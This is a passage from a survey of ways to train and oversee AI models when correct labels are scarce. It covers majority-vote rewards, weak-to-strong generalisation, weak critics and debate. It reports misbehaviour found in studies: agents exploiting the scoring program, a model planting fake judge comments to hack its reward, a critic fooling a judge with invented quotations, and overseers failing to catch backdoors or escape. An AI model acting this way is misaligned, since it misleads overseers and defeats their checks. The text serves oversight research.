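Researchers have also used agreement to train models, by treating the most common answer as correct. On a single problem, this can only strengthen what the model already tends to answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Yet models trained this way often get better.

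Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the improvement by looking at many problems together. All the problems in a batch contribute to a single weight update, so a wrong label on one problem has little influence even on the model's answer to that problem. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors on different problems push the weights in the same direction.

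Suppose a marker gives each attempt a score $r$ of 1 or 0 but reverses it at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected score is

$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves every difference between attempts multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. If 30% of the marks are wrong in this way, the expected update is 40% of the size it would be with correct marks but still points in the right direction.

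Wilson and colleagues compared several kinds of marking error using the same set of answers. They measured the cosine between the expected update and the one that correct marks would produce, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite:

| Source of the marks | Marks that were wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
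| Correct marks reversed to favour short answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct marks reversed to favour short answers | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The 1.01 is sampling error, since a true cosine can't exceed 1.) Unrelated mistakes did almost no harm, but the same number of mistakes badly misdirected training when they followed a shared rule.

The majority's errors in these mathematics problems were almost entirely unrelated to one another, so training could correct some of them, because what the model learned from other problems outweighed the wrong votes. Of 66 hard test problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. Training with correct answers still produced a better model. On a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training by vote, and to 84.5% after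 training with correct answers.

### How agreement goes wrong

Longer training by majority vote has often failed. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained this way improved at first and then rapidly got worse. Before the collapse, the majority answers it was using as training labels had been getting less accurate. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels, but they needed the correct answers to identify them.

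*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. After 846 training steps, a model had learned to give 0 as its final answer to science questions regardless of their content. In one attempt, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

This is consistent with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, who examined only the first 20 steps. Early in training, a model's mistakes mostly differ from problem to problem and cancel out. If the model learns to answer 0 to everything, it makes the same mistake on every problem, and the mistakes no longer cancel out. Training that rewards agreement can thus gradually produce the kind of error it cannot correct. Even in those first 20 steps, the errors of successive updates had a slight tendency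 to point the same way.

Rising agreement can therefore mislead a developer about progress. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training by vote with training on correct answers, using problems from the 2024 AIME. Agreement rose much faster under voting, but accuracy did not benefit.

### Whether confidence is any better

A developer can reward a model for being confident instead of using voting. One measure of confidence, self-certainty, is high when the model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next tokens. *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

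*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares majority voting with four rewards based on confidence. All five eventually failed, whatever settings the researchers chose. Voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Another reward, averaged over the answer, encouraged the model to add repetitive text.

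To diagnose the model, the developer could instead ask it how likely it is to be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models trained with a reward for stating their confidence accurately. Their stated confidence moved closer to their actual accuracy on average, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time can be perfectly calibrated on average by claiming 70% confidence in every answer, but this doesn't show a teacher where it needs help.

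Ordinary training may make the problem worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that marks answers right or wrong causes overconfidence. If so, a developer who first trains a model on tasks with known answers may make its confidence less reliable before needing it on tasks without known answers. Similarly, the struggling algebra pupils' requests for help were a poor guide to how much help they needed.

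Agreement and confidence can still help a supervisor decide what to check. If a model reviews the sixty-page safety argument eight times and reaches different verdicts, an expert should probably read those reviews first. But a model that treats separate papers as independent evidence may overlook their shared assumption every time. The expert would then get eight confident, matching reviews and have no reason to check them.

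## Learning from a teacher who knows less

A supervisor who can't reliably mark a model's work can still give it answers and comments, some of which will be wrong. People also learn from teachers and classmates who make mistakes, and a pupil can end up knowing more than the teacher.

### How much a teacher's knowledge matters

The effect of a teacher's knowledge is hard to isolate, because teachers who know more may also be more motivated or work in better schools. Metzler and Woessmann (2012), in *The impact of teacher subject knowledge on student achievement*, avoided much of this problem with data from Peru, where sixth-grade pupils and their teachers had both taken tests in mathematics and reading. They studied pupils who had the same teacher for both subjects, and looked at whether the pupils did better in the subject their teacher knew better. In simplified form, they estimated $\beta$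 in

$$y_1 - y_2 = \beta\,(T_1 - T_2) + e$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are a pupil's scores in the two subjects, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the teacher's, and $e$ covers anything else that differs between the subjects. A hard-working pupil or an enthusiastic teacher raises both of the pupil's scores, so the subtraction removes that influence. As Metzler and Woessmann's 2010 working paper explains, they used only schools with one class per grade, where nobody could have matched pupils who were good at mathematics with a teacher who was too.

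In mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in the teacher's knowledge raised pupils' scores by about 9% of a standard deviation, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The effect in reading was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

So pupils apparently lose only a little when their teacher knows somewhat less than another teacher. But the study did not examine teachers who knew less than their pupils. It also did not distinguish teachers who lacked knowledge from teachers who confidently taught something false, and pupils with either kind of teacher may have had a textbook to correct them.

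### Discussion among students who are all wrong

In peer instruction, a lecturer asks a multiple-choice question, and students answer it alone, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again. More of them usually get it right the second time, but they may just be copying whoever seems to know the most.

Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, tested this explanation in a university genetics course. After the discussion, students answered a second question alone. It concerned the same concept but had a different story, so a copied answer would not help. The lecturer did not reveal either answer until the end. Bruff (2009), in *Article: Smith et al. (2009)*, gives the results for 16 pairs of questions:

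| Questions | First question, alone | First question, after discussion | Second question, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% correct | 68% | 73% |
| Difficult | 16% correct | 32% | 54% |

Among students who changed from a wrong answer to a right one after discussion, 77% also got the second question right. Even groups where nobody had been right at first improved. Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.* reports that 44% of the students who were still wrong after the discussion got the second question right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

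These figures probably overstate the effect of discussion. Bruff points out that the study had no comparison group of students who spent the same time thinking alone. The gain on difficult questions may also partly reflect how the researchers chose them, since they classified a pair as difficult if few students got its first question right. Some of those first questions will have been harder than their partners by chance, so scores on the second question would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

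*Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts*, a randomised experiment, compared students who discussed their answers with another student to students who explained their answers to themselves. Students who started with a wrong answer corrected it more often after talking to someone who was right than after explaining alone. Talking to someone who was also wrong worked about as well as explaining alone. Discussion among students who are all wrong may therefore help mostly because they have to put their reasoning into words.

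Students can learn as much from explaining as from listening to an expert, at least in some circumstances. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* describes a later experiment with 150 genetics students. They improved about equally after discussing a question with each other and after hearing the lecturer explain it. They improved much more after both, although this took longer. The students who only discussed the question were told the correct answer before the second question, but not the reason for it.

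In all of these studies, somebody outside the group knew the right answer. The students had just heard a lecture on the topic, and the lecturer had put the correct answer among the options, so they only had to recognise it. The researchers also needed the correct answers to tell whether discussion had changed students' minds for the better.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave a large, strong AI model a small, weak one that knew less as its teacher. They used models from the GPT-4 family. The weak model stood in for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future model that knows more than people do.

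The researchers first fine-tuned the weak model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Next, they fine-tuned the strong model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

The student usually did better than its supervisor, a result that Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

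$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Here the ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%. The student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that scored 55% would have −0.25.

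PGR can make a small improvement look large. If the supervisor scored 78% instead of 60%, the gap would be only two points, and a student that gained one point would also have a PGR of 0.5. PGR also requires correct labels to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues note that nobody would have such labels for the tasks that eventually matter, because people can't evaluate those tasks.

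The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, with a PGR of usually about 0.1. This task is the closest to a human supervisor's work, since developers train reward models on such preferences.

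Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor doesn't have to teach the strong model anything new. The model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, and the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The genetics students may have been in a similar position, since the lecture was fresh in their minds but they hadn't yet applied it to the question. A three-year-old who has never built a pyramid doesn't have similar knowledge to draw on, so a tutor who didn't know how the blocks fitted together would help much less.

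### Which mistakes the student copies

A student trained on its supervisor's labels learns to imitate the supervisor's mistakes only if it can predict them.

Suppose the supervisor labels statements as true or false and is right 80% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random. Among true statements, a share $q = 0.8$ will have the label "true". If the student gives that label a probability $p$, its average imitation loss on these statements is

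$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The student therefore learns to give "true" a probability of 0.8 for true statements and, by the same reasoning, 0.2 for false ones. If it always picks the more probable answer, it will be right every time, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong.

Suppose the supervisor still mislabels 20% of statements, but these are exactly the ones longer than fifty words. The student can see how long a statement is. The supervisor labels every long true statement "false", so the student lowers its loss by doing the same. It ends up 80% accurate, like its supervisor, and more data of this kind would only make it copy the supervisor more closely.

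The first student also had to be able to distinguish true statements from false ones on its own. Random mistakes cancel out only if the student can detect what the correctly labelled examples have in common.

Burns and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained simple classifiers on science questions. A student trained on correct labels, some of them reversed at random, became substantially more accurate than its labels, but it improved very little on equally accurate labels from a supervisor it could reproduce perfectly. They then made imitation trivial for language models by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

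In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold when the supervisors are people. Their strong models had not learned to predict the outputs of small models, whereas models trained on human writing get a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including people's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect human errors on hard-to-supervise tasks to be systematic, which would make them even easier to predict.

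Students can also learn the right answers first and the mistakes later. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but the researchers needed correct labels to identify the peak.

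As one remedy, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less, or did slight harm, when the two models were closer in ability. Like other training based on confidence, it can also reinforce the student's own errors.

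Another remedy is a chain of supervisors, in which each model labels data for a slightly stronger one. This improved results on chess, but made little difference on the language tasks and none in predicting preferences.

### When the weaker teacher does harm

A student can end up worse than its teacher if the teacher is working on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak models on ordinary photographs, then had them label distorted photographs, covering 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on these labels was less accurate than the weak one.

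A group of weak teachers worked better. The student began with examples on which all the teachers agreed, then trained on the rest while learning how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without being told which that was. This works if some teachers are more accurate than others on the new material, but the first stage will reinforce any mistake they all make.

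A student that is already better than its teacher can get worse by imitating it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME to match a smaller model that scored 51.3%. The larger model's score fell to about 50%.

The smaller model had recently improved through reinforcement learning, so Feng and colleagues tried to pass on only the improvement. For each response $y$ to a problem $x$, they calculated

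$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

using the small model's probabilities before and after that training. The difference is positive for responses that the training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. When the researchers used it as a reward for the larger model, its score rose to 63.1%. The weak model's general limitations were present both before and after its training, so the subtraction largely removed them.

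In this case, the weaker teacher was a small model that had improved by practising on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the larger model was learning indirectly from those checks. The method saves computation, but it does not help a supervisor who has nothing reliable to train the small model on.

A weak teacher can also be useful for only part of the training. In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) had an image classifier learn from a weaker one at first, then switched the teacher off once the student had beaten it in two consecutive tests. With a teacher that was about 70% accurate, the student reached 65% accuracy after 4 passes through the data instead of 19. With a teacher that was 61% accurate, it needed 37 passes. A good teacher made the student learn faster but didn't make it more accurate in the end. The student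 had correct labels throughout, and the researchers also needed them to know when it had overtaken the teacher.

### Automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched for better ways for a student model to learn from a weak supervisor. The task was again to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. A student at that level does almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

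One of the agents' simpler methods resembles a teacher starting with the material they know best. The student first trained for two passes on the half of the labels that the weak supervisor was most confident about. It then trained for three passes on all the labels, with smaller updates so that the less reliable labels would not undo what it had learned. This method had a PGR of 0.68.

The confident labels were probably not enough by themselves. One of the four human-tuned methods also used confident labels, and none of the four exceeded 0.23. But the agents tried far more variations, so some of the difference could come from better tuning rather than from the order of the labels. The method also assumes that the supervisor is more often right when it is confident, so a supervisor that is confident in a misconception would teach it to the student first.

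Several of the more successful methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, used the supervisor's confidence and the student's predictions to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. It corrected the labels, trained the student on them, then used the student's new predictions to correct them again.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the way they asked the model for its opinion produced preferences too weak to correct the labels. They did not report a full-scale test of the method that had reached 0.97, though it also worked on mathematics and coding tasks with the same small models.

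The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that returned the PGR. Correct labels therefore guided the whole search, even though the student trained only on weak ones. The agents also found ways to exploit this program, and the researchers advise testing the agents' methods on entirely new data. For a task without correct labels, the agents would have to find a method on other tasks and hope it carried over. The attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 suggests this can fail even between two tasks that both involve people's preferences about chat responses.

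### Comments from a weaker critic

A weak supervisor might be more useful as a critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that suggesting something worth checking is easier than giving the answer or deciding whether an answer is right. For example, a critic might say that the reasoning has left out a condition, without knowing what difference the condition makes.

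In the first experiments, which involved no training, a strong model answered a question, a weaker one commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. On a test of following instructions, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, the same pair improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With a different pair, the score on 60 competition problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

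Some of this improvement probably came from giving the strong model a second attempt rather than from the comments. Jin and colleagues did not test how much the model would improve if they simply asked it to revise its answer. They did test bad comments, reusing ones that had previously led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With these comments, the model still scored 68.3% on the instruction-following test, well above its score without revision, which suggests that much of the gain came from looking at the answer again.

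On the science questions, misleading comments could erase the benefit of comments. With 16 attempts at each question, the model found the right answer at least once on 83.8% of them without comments, 90.4% with ordinary comments, and 83.3% with the worst comments.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to do without the critic. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the critic's comment $f$ in the prompt. Training reduced the difference:

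$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The probabilities the model assigns when it sees the comment stay fixed, so it learns to respond without the comment as it would have with it. Phan and colleagues had a similar aim when they removed a hint and trained a model on the answers it had given with that hint.

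After this training, the score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7% without any comments. The score on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training, so a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop.

The training also depends on correct answers at an earlier stage. Before using a comment, Jin and colleagues had the strong model revise its answer, and they kept the comment only if the revised answer was correct and the comment was relevant. This check required a source for the right answer, even though the critic did not have to know it. Phan and colleagues' method depended on a similar check.

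A weak critic who couldn't judge the sixty-page safety argument could still make a valuable comment by asking a routine question, such as whether the ten studies rely on a common assumption. A strong model might then find the assumption and conclude that the evidence is weak. But if the filter relied on the verdict of a reviewer who had missed the assumption, it would count the revised answer as wrong and discard the comment.

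Developers can easily check correctness for instructions such as a word limit, which a program can verify. Where no program can do this, they might try to help people judge more accurately which revised answers are correct, for instance by letting them hear two models debate the answer.

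## Supporting the judge instead of the learner

Classroom scaffolding supports the learner, who is less capable than the teacher. When a model becomes better at a task than its supervisor, training still depends on the supervisor's judgments, so scalable oversight supports the supervisor instead.

Reduction in degrees of freedom is the function on Wood's list of six that applies most directly to helping a judge. A mother who rests her hand over a block leaves her child fewer pieces to think about. A judge who can't tell whether a sixty-page argument is sound might still be able to tell whether one step follows from the step before. But the mother knew which block to cover, while the judge may have to rely on a model to divide up the task, possibly the same model whose work is being judged.

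### Three ways to divide the work

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the model in training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure. The person $H$ chooses some easier subquestions, copies of the model $X$ answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so that

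$$X_{k+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H}(X_k)$$

where $\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_k)$ is the team made up of the person and the copies. The new model can answer harder subquestions, which makes the next team better. This continues for as long as the team outperforms a single copy. The person decides what to ask and how the answers bear on the original question.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. However, a hand-written program replaced the person and always split the problems correctly, so the experiments don't show how well people would split real problems.

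Recursive reward modelling divides up the evaluation instead of the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. A person would have to read a whole novel to score each attempt, so developers first train assistant models to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. The person uses the assistants' reports to score the novel, and those scores are used to train the writing model's reward model. The writing model might later help a person evaluate something even harder.

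The person still decides what makes a good novel and which aspects to check. If no assistant reports on whether the ending makes sense, nothing in the training discourages a senseless one.

In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward only at the other's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine Alice arguing that someone should go on holiday to Alaska and Bob arguing for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes just two weeks. If both have made their best case, the judge only has to settle this last point to choose between the two places.

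The method depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If it holds, a debater does best by being honest.

### Following an error down to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but Alice says 19. The judge can add and can test a single number, but has no time to test all 64. Alice therefore has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

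| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. If her original count had been right, she could have defended it whichever halves Bob disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

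This works because the two halves add up to the whole and Bob always knows which half contains the error. In a less orderly argument, he might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest one cannot answer it concisely.

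Arguing honestly could also take too much computation. In the original theory, the honest debater may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the number of steps the honest side needs to win grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many.

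### People who judge with help

The first experiments were encouraging but small. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts, so that researchers can check the results. Participants could question a chat model that often made mistakes while they answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a short story they had only five minutes to read. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well without help.

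Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in a much larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people, across several conditions, about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

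The people who read a debate had more room to improve because they started below the 50% expected from guessing, and they did not finish far above it. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Unlike those two experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting a judgement into parts. The tasks included spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI agent. A Gemini model divided each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to a person. Across 3,957 items, groups of three people were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on the items that Gemini got wrong by itself, they were 21.8% accurate with help and 36.2% accurate without it.

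The aided groups did better overall because they agreed with Gemini more often, which helped when Gemini was right. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show that the help caused these differences. But a supervisor's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and a method that makes people miss more of them could be harmful even if it raises their average score.

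*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on fact-checking. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than people working unaided. The Turkish pupils who copied GPT Base's answers had likewise let the help replace their own work.

### Models as judges

People are too slow to mark every attempt in a long training run, so developers may use a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate was less reliable with such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

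*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a debate will help. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic addressed the judge, whereas Jin and colleagues' weak critics advised the model itself. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to tell which condition matters more. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

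Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a judge's verdicts to train a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model soon learned reward hacking, earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend. For example, it inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge. Its scores kept rising while its answers got worse.

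With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, so a developer without correct answers would not have to know when to stop training.

The critic needed limits too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, so the researchers capped it at 150 words. They also tried a weaker judge, which the critic could fool with invented quotations. Letting the first model reply to the critic made up for much of this judge's weakness, although it had not helped with the stronger judge. This resembles the contingent rule, in that a judge who needs more help gets more.

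Debate may work unusually well in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ in a game and its opponent has $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

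$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with a rating 400 points lower should therefore win about one game in eleven. But a model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers had many models play four games and measured how their skill in each game rose with their general rating. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success when the overseen model was 400 points ahead in general ability:

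| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but its estimate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. A more hopeful finding is that, on one set of questions, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters with more general ability were no better at persuading them.

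The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches a much stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Ten steps at 90% each would give about 35%. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up along a chain of assistants or later steps could correct them.

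These figures are projections from fitted lines, and the researchers had instructed the stronger models to deceive. The figures are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in practice.

### Parts that still need judgement

The judge in the prime-number debate could be sure of the last step. Bowkis and colleagues object that in research, some parts of an argument will be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Dividing up the sixty-page safety argument would isolate the question of how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another, but would not answer it.

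Bowkis and colleagues grant that dividing a task is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. The parts may need to be much easier, though, if the verdict depends on all of them. Suppose a reviewer would be right about a whole argument 60% of the time. If they divide it into ten parts and are right about each 90% of the time, they will get all ten right only 35% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. They would do better to judge the argument as a whole.

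Debate has an advantage here, because the judge may have to decide only one of the ten parts. But the debaters choose which part, and a dishonest debater will do best by steering towards a part the judge is likely to get wrong.

Another response is to accept that judges make mistakes and measure how often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Researchers could estimate both rates on problems with known answers, but they would have to assume that the rates are similar on problems without known answers.

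### Parts that fail together

The second objection is that the parts can be hard to put back together. In the prime-number debate, the counts for two halves add up, but the ten studies in the safety argument are harder to combine because their uncertainties are correlated.

Suppose that each study would fail to detect a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the framework they all rely on is wrong, in which case none of them would detect anything. The chance that all ten miss a scheming model becomes

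$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.10$$

which is about a hundred times higher. A reviewer could assess each study perfectly and still be wrong by this factor after treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine parts like these. They add that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

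One reply is to have the debaters argue about the dependence too. A debater rewarded for attacking the argument has an incentive to point out the shared framework, even if the judge hasn't noticed it. But the judge then has to decide how likely the framework is to be wrong. If the judge settles on 1% instead of 10%, the result falls from about 0.10 to about 0.01. The debate has turned a problem the judge might have missed into a narrower question that still requires judgement.

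Bowkis and colleagues propose replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that convey the same information, so that a reviewer would have fewer dependencies to work out. They would score the new studies by how well a separate model could use them to predict the original conclusions. However, if all the original studies made the same mistake, this score would favour replacements that preserved it.

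The judges' mistakes can also be correlated. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, from Anthropic and Google, but only 0.41 between those of people and models. A panel that includes people may therefore catch mistakes that several models would all miss, as long as the people don't see the models' answers first.

### Whether the support can fade

A teacher can withdraw help because the pupil improves while the task stays the same. Judges may improve too. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, though the difference could be due to chance. But even a judge who learns from every debate will need more help if the models improve faster than the judge does.

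In recursive reward modelling, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation as the assistants become more capable. This is close to the opposite of fading, in which a pupil gradually takes over the work from the tutor. Here the helpers take over the work from the person they are helping. Their support is more like a calculator that pupils keep using all their lives.

Some of these procedures are unnecessary once a model is trained. A model trained by debate can answer a question without a debate, and a model trained by iterated amplification no longer needs a person to choose subquestions. But developers need the procedures again to train the next model or to check whether the current one is still right.

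A judge's need for help might also stop growing if there is a limit to how well anyone can do the task. Engels and colleagues give the example of noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. A judge who can follow every move would need no extra help to judge a more intelligent player. Research has no such obvious limit, and Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable models to design more elaborate experiments that are harder for people to evaluate.

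## Ordering tasks from easy to hard, and from checkable to uncheckable

If a supervisor can't judge a task even with help, they can train a model on other tasks that someone can check and hope the skill carries over. Teachers set exercises with the same hope, because pupils can't practise every problem they will meet later.

### Starting with easy tasks

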